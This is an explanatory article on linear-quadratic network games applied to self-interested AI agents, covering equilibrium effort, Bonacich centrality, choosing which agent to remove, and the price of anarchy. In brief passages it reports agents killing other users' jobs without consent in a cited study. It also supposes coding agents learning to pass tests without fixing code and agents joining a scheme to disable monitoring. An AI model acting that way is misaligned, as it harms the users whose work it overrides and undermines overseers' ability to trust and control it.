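# Choosing who interacts with whom among self-interested AI agents: what linear-quadratic network games show

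## What is a linear-quadratic network game, and what can a designer of AI agents choose in it?

A linear-quadratic network game is a mathematical model of agents who each choose how much of something to do, where the return to an agent's effort depends on how much its neighbours in a network do. Each agent tries to maximise its own payoff, which is quadratic in its own action and linear in its neighbours' actions (hence the name). Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) solved the game for a general pattern of links in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*. Economists have since applied it to pupils' effort at school, crime, and research by collaborating firms, as Golub recounts in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2026).

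Some groups of AI agents fit the same description. Suppose a software company runs four coding agents on one product and scores each agent only on the features it finishes, so an agent earns nothing for helping another. An agent gets more out of an hour's work if it can read a colleague's notes and reuse its tests, and this benefit grows as the colleague writes more. The company may be unable or unwilling to change what the agents want, but it decides which of them share context. It is therefore a designer, a party that chooses the links between agents but not the agents' actions.

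### The payoff, term by term

Let x_i stand for the amount of effort agent i chooses, which can be zero or more. Its payoff is

u_i = a_i x_i − ½x_i² + δ Σ_j g_ij x_i x_j

The first term is the benefit of working alone, which is a_i per unit of effort. The second is the cost of effort, which rises faster than effort does. At effort level x_i, a small increase in effort adds x_i per unit to the cost, so an agent with no neighbours works until x_i = a_i.

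The third term is the spillover from neighbours. The number g_ij is 1 if agent j's work matters to agent i and 0 if it does not, and δ measures how strongly it matters. Because the term multiplies x_i by x_j, a neighbour's notes make each unit of agent i's own work more productive by δx_j, but are worth nothing to agent i if it does no work.

The link matrix G is a square table of all the g_ij, with a row and a column for every agent and zeros on the diagonal. It describes the interaction network, which is whose actions change whose payoffs. In the simplest case G is symmetric, so help runs both ways along a link. G can also be asymmetric. For example, an agent that maintains a library may do a great deal for the agents that import it and get little back. Golub counts symmetry among the assumptions that most applications are likely to violate.

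*Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) uses this version of the game as its benchmark, with α and φ in place of a and δ. The payoff above omits a term from the 2006 original through which every agent crowds out every other agent equally, whether or not they are linked.

### What selfish agents do, and what they ignore

To find agent i's best choice, hold everyone else's effort fixed and ask where one more bit of work stops paying. Setting the derivative of u_i to zero gives the best reply

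x_i = a_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j

which is the agent's standalone effort plus δ times the total effort of its neighbours. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which every agent is making its best reply to all the others at once, so that none can gain by changing its action alone.

Two linked agents with a_i = 1 and δ = 0.1 are enough to see it work. Each starts at 1, the effort it would choose in isolation. Seeing the other at 1, each moves to 1.1. Seeing 1.1, each moves to 1.11, then to 1.111, and so on towards 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, where neither wants to move again. Golub uses the same back-and-forth to motivate equilibrium in networks of any size: agents that keep responding to last period's actions end up there, provided the spillovers are not so strong that effort grows without limit. (With more than two agents the resting point depends on where each agent sits in the network, through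 a formula that counts walks along the links.)

Each agent earns about 0.617, so equilibrium welfare, the sum of all payoffs when each agent does what is best for itself, is about 1.235. If agent 1 raised its action to 1.25 and agent 2 didn't change its own, agent 1 would lose about 0.010 and agent 2 would gain about 0.015. The total payoff would rise, but agent 1 has no reason to make the change. Economists call the effect on agent 2 an externality, meaning an effect of one agent's action on others' payoffs that the agent ignores when it chooses. If someone could set both actions, the best choice would be 1.25 for each, which gives a total payoff of 1.25. This highest attainable total on a given network is the welfare optimum. Equilibrium welfare is only a little more than one per cent below it here, because there is a single link and the spillover is weak.

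Adding payoffs together only makes sense if they are measured on a common scale. If agents' costs rise at different rates, dividing each agent's payoff by its cost rate restores the cost term ½x_i² without changing any agent's behaviour. But, as Golub points out, it also changes how much each agent counts in the total. This hardly matters for four agents that one company scores in finished features. If the agents belong to four different firms, someone has to decide how much weight each agent's payoff gets before total welfare is well defined.

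### Complements and substitutes

When δ is positive, more work by one agent makes more work by its neighbour worthwhile. Their actions are then strategic complements. When δ is negative, more by one makes less by the other worthwhile, and the actions are strategic substitutes. Ballester and colleagues define the two by the sign of a single quantity, the rate at which j's action changes the marginal return to i's, which in the payoff above is δg_ij. (A warning for anyone who goes to the literature: Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, put a minus sign in front of δ, so their positive δ means substitutes.)

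In this payoff, substitutes are also harmful, because a negative δ means that a busy neighbour both discourages an agent and lowers its payoff. In other games, substitutes can be beneficial. Bramoullé and Kranton describe local public goods, where people benefit from what their neighbours provide and so provide less themselves. A shared list of known bugs would work this way, because an agent whose colleague has already found the bugs is better off and searches less.

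In the general class of games that Bramoullé and Kranton study, each agent's payoff can include an extra term that depends only on the other agents' actions. Agent i cannot affect that term, so its best reply stays the same, but the sum of payoffs can change by any amount. Two deployments could therefore have agents taking identical actions even though an extra link would raise welfare in one and lower it in the other. To decide who should be linked, a designer needs to know how each agent's work affects the others, as well as what the agents do.

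### What the symbols could stand for in an AI system

Effort x_i must be a quantity the agent chooses, such as the number of tokens it uses on a job, experiments it runs, or entries it writes to a shared store. If the surrounding software gives every agent a fixed token allowance and every agent uses all of it, x_i is constant, and links can change payoffs but not behaviour. A ceiling that binds only sometimes is less of a problem. Bramoullé and Kranton handle it by having the agent take the permitted action nearest to its unconstrained best reply.

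The standalone benefit a_i is how much the agent gains from its own task, given its skill. The cost is whatever the agent gives up by working more, such as tokens charged to its budget or time taken from other work that also counts towards its score. The cost is assumed to be quadratic for convenience. Golub calls such specific payoff functions "very unrealistic" but useful for showing certain phenomena sharply, which seems the right way to treat them here.

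A link g_ij = 1 could represent access to another agent's memory, a message channel, or a joint task in which one agent builds on the other's output. The intensity δ is then how much each unit of a neighbour's work raises the return to a unit of the agent's own work. If δ = 0.1 and a_i = 1, a neighbour working at level 1 makes each unit of agent i's effort worth a tenth more than it would be in isolation. In principle, a designer could estimate δ by measuring how much an agent's score improves per extra token with and without the neighbour's notes.

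### Who affects whom, and who sees whom

A message channel can let one agent use another's work, which changes payoffs, or just let it find out what the other is doing. The model treats these two functions separately. The links through which agents observe or hear from each other form the information network, which can differ from the interaction network. In *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems* (2026), one matrix determines whose actions enter whose payoffs, and the players communicate around a cycle specified independently of that matrix.

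Granting an agent permission to communicate can therefore change either network or both. Giving an agent access to a colleague's code repository changes both, because the agent can then reuse the code and see how much of it there is. A dashboard of everyone's progress changes only the information agents have. Agents that draw on the same token budget affect each other even if they have no information about each other.

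*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests almost exactly this last case. In one environment, four to sixteen simulated researchers each had an AI agent with jobs to run overnight. The agents shared a token budget too small for all the jobs, whether or not they could message each other. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best possible value without messages and 30% with them. In a second environment, each patient's agent had to get its patient into a fully booked clinic. Opus 5 teams handled 81.0% of cases successfully without a message channel and 69.5% with one, although agents without the channel could still read shared patient notes. Messaging left the interaction unchanged in both environments, but it substantially improved results in the first and worsened them in the second.

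The basic game leaves out such effects because it assumes that all agents know all the payoffs and the whole network, so a dashboard would give them no new information. An agent that cannot see its neighbours has to guess the sum Σ_j g_ij x_j in its best reply, and it acts on the guess. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026) studies a designer who steers such agents by distorting what they see, without changing their objectives or incentives. The agents see only a local neighbourhood and rely on simplified models of the rest of the network.

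### When AI agents are self-interested, and who controls the links

"Self-interested" describes what an agent maximises and does not imply greed or malice. Agents are self-interested in this sense when they work for different owners, when training rewards each one for its own output, or when each is responsible for a separate budget. Products in which agents work for different owners already exist. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) cite two in the blog version of *Worse Together*, a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents fill one group cart and an OpenAI product that gives each person an agent in a space shared with teammates.

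Linear-quadratic network games, as used here, model self-interested agents, so they exclude agents with one shared reward. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents that together reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They had one list of 60 statements to prove, a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes, and a hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers. If every agent in the model has the sum of all payoffs as its objective, the externality disappears, because each agent counts its neighbours' gains as its own. The equilibrium is then the welfare optimum, provided spillovers are weak enough for an optimum to exist. Such a team can still fail. Martin reports that in an earlier attempt at the same theorem, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. Links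 matter in such teams too, but for a different reason, which a theory of selfish play does little to explain.

Agents that run the same model can still have separate objectives. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten identical agents played a series of games, each for its own payoff. Agents with separate owners, in turn, do not always act selfishly. In the shared-budget environment of Paliskara and colleagues, GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. A designer therefore needs to test whether a given agent maximises its own u_i.

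The main reason to control the links and not the objectives is that the operator of a shared workspace can change only the links. An agent's objective comes from its user's instructions and from training at the company that built the model. The operator can't edit either of these, but can decide who joins a channel or reads a folder. Standard tools for this exist. *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) describes a protocol through which one agent hands work to another, and a gateway that sets routing and policy for the traffic.

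Ilami and Heydari doubt that designers often have this control. They think the interaction network usually comes with the task (a market's counterparties, a supply chain, an established division of labour) and an operator can rarely redraw it, so they study information links instead. This is true of markets but less true of the four coding agents, whose spillovers run through notes and tests that the company can share or withhold. A designer can cut a link by withholding access if access is all that creates it, but agents linked by a common calendar stay linked until someone splits the calendar. Even when access creates all the links, the network may change, because large software projects develop new interdependencies as they grow, as Anthropic observed in August 2026 when it set swarms of agents to build a fantasy game.

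### Four agents, four networks

Return to the company's four agents, with a_i = 1 for each and δ = 0.1, and suppose it can link them as it likes. It could leave them unconnected. It could put them in a ring, where each agent shares context with two others, or in a star, where agent 1 shares with everyone and the rest share only with agent 1. Or it could connect them all. The link matrices for the ring and the star are

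```
Ring              Star
0 1 0 1           0 1 1 1
1 0 1 0           1 0 0 0
0 1 0 1           1 0 0 0
1 0 1 0           1 0 0 0
```

If the agents ignore their new links and keep working at level 1, as they would alone, each link adds 0.1 to the payoff of each agent it connects.

| Network | Links | Total payoff if all stay at 1 | Best reply when all others are at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
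| Ring | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Star | 3 | 2.6 | 1.3 for agent 1, 1.1 for the rest |
| All connected | 6 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

Agents will stay at 1 only in the unconnected group. In the star, agent 1 moves to 1.3 and the others move to 1.1. Each agent then does best to respond to these new levels, agent 1 by moving to 1.33 and the others by moving to 1.13, which leads to further moves.

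## Why does an agent's position in the network set how much it does?

In the star, the agents' adjustments get smaller each time, and their effort settles at about 1.340 for agent 1 and 1.134 for each of the others. All four agents have the same skill and payoff function, so agent 1 works harder only because it has three neighbours, while the others, the leaves of the star, have one each.

### Solving for the equilibrium

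In equilibrium the best-reply equation x_i = a_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j holds for all four agents at once. Stacking the four equations into columns gives

x = a + δGx

and moving the last term to the left gives (I − δG)x = a, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column unchanged when it multiplies it. If I − δG has an inverse, then

x = (I − δG)⁻¹a

The star is small enough to solve by hand. The three leaves are interchangeable, so they all exert the same effort, ℓ, while the centre exerts c. Then c = 1 + 0.3ℓ, because the centre responds to three leaves, and ℓ = 1 + 0.1c. Substituting the second equation into the first gives c = 1.3 + 0.03c, so c = 1.3/0.97, or about 1.340, and ℓ is about 1.134.

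With k leaves, the same steps give an effort of (1 + kδ)/(1 − kδ²) for the centre and (1 + δ)/(1 − kδ²) for each leaf. The ratio of the centre's effort to a leaf's is (1 + kδ)/(1 + δ), which rises with δ, so position matters more when spillovers are stronger. *Who's Who in Crime Networks. Wanted the Key Player* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2004) works through the case of two leaves, where the players are criminals who learn from each other.

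### Each term is a round of reactions

For an ordinary number r between 0 and 1, 1/(1 − r) equals 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on. The matrix version is

x = a + δGa + δ²G²a + δ³G³a + …

The first term is the effort each agent would make alone. The second is its reaction to its neighbours' standalone effort, the third is its reaction to their reactions, and so on.

| Term | Agent 1 | Each leaf |
|---|---|---|
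| a | 1 | 1 |
| δGa | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| δ²G²a | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| δ³G³a | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| δ⁴G⁴a | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Sum of all terms | 1.340 | 1.134 |

These numbers come from counting walks. A walk is a sequence of links, each starting where the previous one ended, and it can repeat links and agents. The 2006 paper calls walks "paths". The entry of Gᵏ in row i and column j is the number of walks of k links from i to j. Agent 1 has three walks of length one, three of length two (out to a leaf and back) and nine of length three. Multiplying these by 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gives 0.3, 0.03 and 0.009.

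Agents with no link between them can affect each other through walks. Agents 2 and 3 are both leaves, but the walk 2–1–3 connects them. If agent 3's standalone benefit rose by 1, agent 3 would work about 1.010 more, agent 1 would respond with 0.103 more, and agent 2 would respond to agent 1 with 0.010 more. *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses* (Golub, 2018) interprets walks as such chains of best responses. In the matrix M = (I − δG)⁻¹, the entry m_ij is the discounted number of walks from i to j, and also the amount by which i's effort rises when j's standalone benefit a_j rises by 1.

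### Bonacich centrality

Agent i's Bonacich centrality, b_i, is the sum of row i of M. It counts the walks that start at agent i, with longer walks discounted more. When every agent's standalone benefit a_i is 1, agent i's equilibrium effort equals b_i. When standalone benefits differ, effort equals the same count with each walk weighted by a_j, the standalone benefit of the agent j where it ends.

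The measure comes from sociology and is older than the game. In *Power and Centrality*, Bonacich (1987) proposed a family of measures with a parameter for how much an agent's standing depends on that of its contacts. His version leaves out the walk of length zero and scales the result. Apart from the scaling, the 2006 version is 1 plus δ times his. In one of his examples, A has one subordinate, B, who has two, C and D. If only direct subordinates count, B ranks first. If the parameter is above 0.5, A ranks first, because A reaches C and D through B. The ranking therefore depends on a parameter that a sociologist has to choose.

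In the game, no one has to choose the discount factor in Bonacich's measure, because it is δ, the strength of the spillover in the agents' payoffs. Ballester and colleagues present this as a reason to use Bonacich's measure over the many other centrality measures. The 2004 paper also cites some evidence from people, a study by Haynie of American adolescents in which Bonacich centrality accounted for 21 per cent of the differences in how closely a teenager's delinquency tracked that of friends. This is weak support for the mechanism, because it is a correlation and teenagers choose their friends.

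### The 2006 theorem

Ballester and colleagues prove the result for a broader game, in which some pairs of agents can encourage each other while others discourage each other. They start from the cross-effects, σ_ij, the rate at which j's effort changes the marginal return to i's. They then split these effects, together with each agent's effect on its own marginal return, into three parts. With a common standalone benefit a, the payoff becomes

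u_i = a x_i − ½(β + γ)x_i² − γ Σ_{j≠i} x_i x_j + δ Σ_j g_ij x_i x_j

The parameter β is own concavity, the part of the fall in an agent's marginal return that comes only from its own effort. γ is uniform global substitution, which means that every agent's effort lowers every other agent's marginal return by the same amount. The last term is local complementarity, which varies from pair to pair.

γ is the size of the most negative cross-effect, or zero if none is negative. Adding γ to every cross-effect leaves none below zero. The largest result is δ, and dividing every result by δ gives link strengths g_ij between 0 and 1. For example, if linked pairs in the star had a cross-effect of 0.08 and unlinked pairs −0.02, γ would be 0.02, δ would be 0.1 and G would be the star matrix again. A link therefore means complementarity relative to the pair with the most negative cross-effect, so two agents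 with no effect on each other can count as weakly linked.

Let ρ(G) be the spectral radius of G, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, which measures how strongly feedback builds up around the network. The theorem states that if β > δρ(G), the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which every agent's effort is positive and equal to

x_i = a b_i / (β + γB)

Here b_i is agent i's Bonacich centrality with discount factor δ/β, and B is the sum of all the b_i. Global substitution is a form of crowding that divides everyone's effort by the same amount, so relative effort still depends only on centrality. Setting β = 1 and γ = 0 gives the coding agents' game, with the condition δρ(G) < 1. Assuming symmetric links simplifies the exposition, but the equilibrium result also holds for asymmetric ones.

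The simple game has only one equilibrium. When δ is positive, an agent's best reply is never below a_i, so no agent stops working. Every equilibrium must then solve x = a + δGx, which has one solution. When γ is above zero, other agents' work could in principle reduce an agent's own to zero, and the proof needs an extra step to rule that out.

The authors argue that when payoffs are smooth but not quadratic, the same decomposition at an equilibrium makes Bonacich centrality a first-order approximation to what agents do. This gives some reason to rely on centrality when payoffs are nearly quadratic over the range of effort that matters, but not when agents change their effort by large amounts.

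### When feedback is too strong

In the star, feedback is multiplied by 3δ² every two rounds, because the centre's effort affects three leaves and each leaf's effort affects the centre in return. The spectral radius is the square root of 3, about 1.732, so the condition fails once δ reaches about 0.577. At δ = 0.6 the matrix still has an inverse, but the formula gives efforts of −35 for the centre and −20 for the leaves, and agents cannot choose negative effort.

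No other finite equilibrium exists either. In a finite equilibrium, each agent's effort would have to be at least its standalone effort. It would therefore have to be at least its standalone effort plus its reaction to its neighbours' standalone effort, and so on for any number of rounds. When δρ(G) is 1 or more, those sums grow without limit for at least one agent, so no finite effort is large enough. If all the agents scale up together, the benefit of each other's work rises at least as fast as the cost of effort, so none of them has a reason to stop. Real agents would reach a token budget first, and the budget would then determine their effort.

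Adding agents can break the condition even if δ stays the same. When n agents are all connected, the spectral radius is n − 1. With δ = 0.1, five agents in one shared channel each work at about 1.67, nine work at 5 and ten work at 10. With eleven there is no equilibrium. In practice δ would probably fall as the channel filled up, since no agent can make equal use of ten colleagues' notes. A designer who doesn't want to compute eigenvalues can use a cruder test from Ballester and colleagues. In a connected network with L links, the condition holds whenever δ√(2L + n − 1) < 1.

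Position matters more than skill as δρ(G) approaches 1. Golub shows that relative efforts then depend less and less on the a_i and converge to eigenvector centrality, where each agent's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores. In the star, the centre's effort approaches about 1.73 times a leaf's, compared with 1.18 times at δ = 0.1.

### Getting there by trial and error

The same condition guarantees that the back-and-forth of best replies ends at the equilibrium. In matrix form, each round is x(t+1) = a + δGx(t). The equilibrium x* satisfies x* = a + δGx*. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

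x(t+1) − x* = δG(x(t) − x*)

so after t rounds the initial error has been multiplied by (δG)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero exactly when δρ(G) < 1. In the star, even if all four agents start at 5, the centre goes to 2.5, 1.45, 1.375 and 1.344, and the leaves to 1.5, 1.25, 1.145 and 1.138. After four rounds everyone is within 0.004 of equilibrium.

Agents can reach equilibrium without knowing the whole network, which makes it a more plausible prediction for AI agents. Each agent needs to know only its own payoff and the total effort of its neighbours in the last round. It must also choose the effort that maximizes its payoff given that total, and whether language models do so has to be tested by experiment.

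### More links, more work

When efforts are complements, adding a link or raising δ makes some terms of the walk series larger and none smaller, so every agent works at least as hard as before. Ballester and colleagues prove that adding a link still raises total effort when there is also global substitution, although some agents may do less.

How much a link adds to total effort depends on which links already exist. The first link among four unconnected agents adds 0.222, and the sixth, which completes the network, adds 0.365 because more walks run through it. A link between two leaves of the star adds 0.286. Doubling δ to 0.2 in the star more than doubles the extra effort that links create, from 0.742 to 1.909.

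Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2021), in *Structural Interventions in Networks*, derive a quick test for moving a link when all standalone benefits are equal. The move raises total effort if the product of the Bonacich centralities of the two agents it would connect is larger than the product for the two agents it connects now. Some moves that fail this test also raise total effort.

Welfare follows directly from effort. An agent's payoff is x_i(a_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j) − ½x_i². In equilibrium the bracket is the agent's best reply, which is x_i itself, so the payoff is x_i² − ½x_i², or ½x_i². Equilibrium welfare is therefore half the sum of squared efforts:

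W = ½ Σ_i x_i²

For the company's four agents, with δ = 0.1, the results are:

| Network | Effort in equilibrium | Total effort | Equilibrium welfare | δ must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 1 | 4 | 2 | no limit |
| Star | 1.340 for agent 1, 1.134 for the rest | 4.742 | 2.827 | 0.577 |
| Ring | 1.25 | 5 | 3.125 | 0.5 |
| All connected | 1.429 | 5.714 | 4.082 | 0.333 |

In equilibrium, an agent with effort x_i earns a payoff of ½x_i². More links never reduce anyone's effort in this game, so they never reduce anyone's payoff either. Because effort is squared, if two networks have the same total effort, the one with more unequal efforts has higher welfare. Welfare in every linked network here is still below the optimum. The formula holds only in equilibrium, and an agent that works more than its best reply earns less than ½x_i².

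### Which agent to remove

More effort has so far been good for the agents, but the activity may harm everyone else. Suppose the coding agents are learning from each other how to pass tests without fixing the code, and x_i is how much agent i does this. The company can shut down one agent. Ballester and colleagues define the key player as the agent whose removal reduces total activity the most.

The obvious candidate is the most active agent, but removing an agent has two effects. Its own activity disappears, and the others do less because they have lost a neighbour, or a neighbour of a neighbour. With equal standalone benefits of 1, the two effects add up to the agent's intercentrality:

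b_i² / m_ii

where m_ii is the discounted number of walks that start and end at agent i, including the walk of length zero.

Sun and colleagues derive this by leaving the network unchanged and lowering a_i until agent i chooses zero effort. Agent i then has no effect on its neighbours, so the others behave as if it were gone. Lowering a_i by 1 reduces agent i's effort by m_ii, so reducing its effort from b_i to zero takes a cut of b_i/m_ii. Each unit of that cut reduces total effort by b_i, so total effort falls by b_i²/m_ii. For the centre of the star, the cut is 1.3 and total effort falls by 1.3 × 1.340, or 1.742. This is right because the three remaining agents go back to an effort of 1 each.

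Intercentrality also equals the discounted number of walks that touch agent i at least once. Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *Influence and Connectivity in Networks*, split each such walk where it first reaches i. The second part can be any walk starting at i, and the discounted number of these is b_i. The first part is a walk that reaches i only at its end. The discounted number of these is b_i/m_ii, because dividing by m_ii removes the walks that reach i and then loop back to it. Multiplying the two counts gives the intercentrality formula, b_i²/m_ii. An agent whose centrality comes largely from walks that loop back to itself is therefore less important to remove than its centrality suggests.

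The 2006 paper illustrates the difference with eleven agents. Agents 2 to 6 are all linked to each other, and so are agents 7 to 11. Agent 1 connects the two groups through links to agents 2, 6, 7 and 11. Those four have five links each, and every other agent, including agent 1, has four.

| Agent | b_i at δ = 0.1 | Intercentrality at δ = 0.1 | b_i at δ = 0.2 | Intercentrality at δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
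| 1 (the bridge) | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| 2, 6, 7, 11 | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

Agent 2 and its three equivalents are the most active at both values of δ. At δ = 0.1 they are also the best to remove, but at δ = 0.2 it's better to remove agent 1. Removing agent 1 cuts the groups off from each other, so no feedback passes between them. This matters at δ = 0.2 because long walks carry a lot of weight when δ is close to the limit above which this network has no equilibrium. When δ is very small, only direct links matter, and Ballester and colleagues show that the key player is then an agent with the most links.

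### Removing more than one

A company that can shut down two agents won't always reduce total activity the most by removing the key player, recomputing, and removing the next one. At δ = 0.2, removing agent 1 and then, say, agent 2 lowers total activity from 91.7 to 35. Removing agents 2 and 7 together lowers it to 24.4, even though neither is the key player. Once agent 1 is gone, the two groups are separate, so removing agent 2 shrinks only one of them and leaves the other with all five members. Removing agents 2 and 7 takes one member from each group and half the links of agent 1, the bridge between them.

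Two agents with many walks in common are a poor pair to remove, because a walk that touches both disappears only once. In a ten-agent example from Sun and colleagues, every agent has three links and the same Bonacich centrality, and two agents tie for key player. Removing both of them reduces activity by 8.75, while removing the best pair, which includes neither, reduces it by 10.29.

*Delinquent Networks* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2010) extends the policy from removing single players to removing groups or links. Finding the best group is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This hardly matters for a small deployment, since eleven agents form only 55 pairs and a computer can check them all. For a large one, removing agents one at a time is a reasonable fallback. The reduction from removing a group is a count of the walks it touches, and a standard result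 for such counts guarantees that the step-by-step method achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible reduction. In the eleven-agent example it achieves 84 per cent.

### Using this in a deployment

Disconnecting an agent reduces total activity by less than removing it, because a disconnected agent goes on working at a_i, the level it would choose without neighbours. The reduction is the agent's intercentrality minus a_i. If all the a_i are equal, disconnection and removal rank the agents in the same order. If they differ, removing agent i reduces total activity by b_i times its equilibrium effort, divided by m_ii, so the designer needs to know each a_i. If the activity is useful and one agent must be removed, the best choice is the agent with the lowest intercentrality.

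The ranking can change completely if agents choose between doing something and not doing it. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) studies such on/off choices and finds that a different centrality measure determines behaviour. An agent that seems peripheral can be the key player, because removing it may cause one neighbour to stop, then that neighbour's neighbours, and so on. The 2006 model fits decisions about how much to game tests, while deciding whether to join a scheme to disable monitoring is closer to an on/off choice.

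Even in the 2006 model, the best agent to remove need not be the best one to modify. At δ = 0.2 in the eleven-agent network, removing agent 1 reduces total activity the most, but a small cut in a_i reduces it the most when applied to agent 2. *Agents that Matter* (2026) reports a similar split in teams of language-model agents, although these agents work on shared tasks and so aren't playing the selfish game. Removing an agent reduced the team's success in 91 per cent of the cases measured. In every team where a central orchestrator directed the other agents, removing the orchestrator did the most damage. Replacing an agent's underlying model had much smaller effects, 46 per cent of them positive, and the agents that mattered most differed between the two interventions.

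## How far does selfish play fall short, and can links alone close the gap?

The four coding agents each earn more in every linked network than they do alone, but they still put in too little effort because each ignores how its effort benefits its neighbours. The loss is the difference between welfare at equilibrium and the highest welfare possible on the same network.

### The best total on a given network

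Adding up the payoffs gives

W(x) = Σ_i a_i x_i − ½ Σ_i x_i² + δ Σ_i Σ_j g_ij x_i x_j

Agent i's effort enters the last term twice for each neighbour j, once through i's own payoff and once through j's. Setting the derivative of W with respect to x_i to zero therefore gives

x_i = a_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j + δ Σ_j g_ji x_j

Without the last sum, this would be agent i's best reply. The last sum is the externality. When links are symmetric the two sums are equal, so x_i = a_i + 2δ Σ_j g_ij x_j for every agent, and

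x = (I − 2δG)⁻¹a

This is the equilibrium formula with 2δ in place of δ, so the efforts a planner would dictate are the equilibrium efforts of a game with spillovers twice as strong, as Belhaj, Bervoets and Deroïan (2016) remark in *Efficient networks in games with local complementarities*. If agent 1 works one unit more, its link to agent 2 raises each agent's payoff by δx_2. Agent 1 considers only its own gain, while the planner counts both.

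Selfish agents underweight long chains of reactions more than short ones. A walk of k links has weight δᵏ in equilibrium effort and 2ᵏδᵏ in optimal effort, so a three-link chain gets an eighth of the weight it should have.

Optimal welfare is ½ Σ_i a_i x_i, with each x_i at its optimal level, while equilibrium welfare is ½ Σ_i x_i², with each x_i at its equilibrium level. The formula for optimal welfare holds because, at the optimum, the spillover δ Σ_j g_ij x_j that agent i receives equals ½(x_i − a_i), and substituting this into the agent's payoff gives ½a_i x_i. In the ring, each agent should work at 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.667, which gives total welfare of 3.333.

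| Network | Effort at the optimum | Equilibrium welfare | Optimal welfare | Shortfall | Share of the possible gain reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | none possible |
| Star | 1.818 for agent 1, 1.364 for the rest | 2.827 | 2.955 | 0.13 | 87% |
| Ring | 1.667 | 3.125 | 3.333 | 0.21 | 84% |
| All connected | 2.5 | 4.082 | 5 | 0.92 | 69% |

The possible gain is the difference between optimal welfare on the network and the 2 that the agents earn with no links.

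The optimum has the highest total payoff, but it may not be better for every agent. In the star, all four agents would gain by moving to it, although agent 1 would gain least, going from 0.898 to 0.909. If δ were 0.05, agent 1 would lose slightly, going from 0.671 to 0.670, because it would lose more by working harder for its three neighbours than it would gain from their extra effort.

A finite optimum exists only if 2δρ(G) < 1, so δ must stay below half the value at which equilibrium breaks down. When all four agents are connected, the limits are 0.167 for the optimum and 0.333 for the equilibrium. At δ = 0.2, the agents settle at an effort of 2.5 each and earn 12.5 in total. If they all worked at a common level x, the total would be 4x + 0.4x², which grows without limit as x rises. Real agents would then reach their best total by using up their token budgets.

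### What selfish agents maximise together

There is a second way to see the factor of two, and it requires no derivatives. Consider the function

Φ(x) = Σ_i a_i x_i − ½ Σ_i x_i² + ½δ Σ_i Σ_j g_ij x_i x_j

Φ differs from W only in the ½ before the link term. When one agent changes its effort and the others don't, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff, which makes Φ a potential function. For example, suppose two linked agents both work at 1, with δ = 0.1. If agent 1 moves to 1.1, its payoff and Φ both rise by 0.005. Agent 2's payoff rises by 0.01, so W rises by 0.015.

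*Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2014) proves that, in a large class of network games, the Nash equilibria are the maxima and saddle points of the potential Φ over all non-negative efforts. When δρ(G) < 1, Φ has a single maximum and no saddle points, so that maximum is the only equilibrium. Agents who each pursue only their own payoff then choose the same efforts as a single optimiser maximising Φ would.

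The double sum includes every link twice, once from each end, and the ½ in Φ corrects for this. A link between agents i and j therefore contributes δx_i x_j to Φ and 2δx_i x_j to W. Selfish agents behave as if they were jointly maximising a total in which every link is worth half its true value. Doubling δ in Φ gives W, which is again the result of Belhaj and colleagues.

Making agents better at pursuing their own payoffs therefore does not help, because they will only reach the peak of Φ faster and more precisely, and the peak of W is somewhere else.

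### The price of anarchy

The table above assumes four equally skilled agents. To find out how bad things can get on a given network, Golub lets the standalone benefits a_i be any positive numbers and takes the worst case. The price of anarchy is the highest ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare that results. If ρ is the spectral radius of δG, then

price of anarchy = (1 − ρ)² / (1 − 2ρ)

The proof uses the eigenvectors of δG. If agents' efforts are proportional to an eigenvector, the spillovers they receive equal those efforts multiplied by the eigenvalue λ. If the standalone benefits a_i are also proportional to that eigenvector, equilibrium effort is a_i/(1 − λ) and optimal effort is a_i/(1 − 2λ). Equilibrium welfare is then ½ Σ_i a_i² divided by (1 − λ)², and optimal welfare is the same sum divided by 1 − 2λ. Optimal welfare is therefore (1 − λ)²/(1 − 2λ) times equilibrium welfare.

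Any set of standalone benefits is a mixture of these patterns. Because G is symmetric, the patterns are at right angles, so each welfare total is the sum of the patterns' contributions. The overall ratio is therefore a weighted average of the patterns' ratios and can't exceed the largest, which belongs to λ = ρ. In a connected network, that pattern has only positive entries, so it is a possible set of standalone benefits and the worst case can occur.

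In the ring and the fully connected network, equal standalone benefits are the worst case because every agent has the same number of links. The formula therefore gives the same ratios as the table, 1.067 and 1.225. The star's worst case is 1.046, only slightly above the 1.045 for equal benefits, and it requires agent 1's standalone benefit to be 1.73 times everyone else's.

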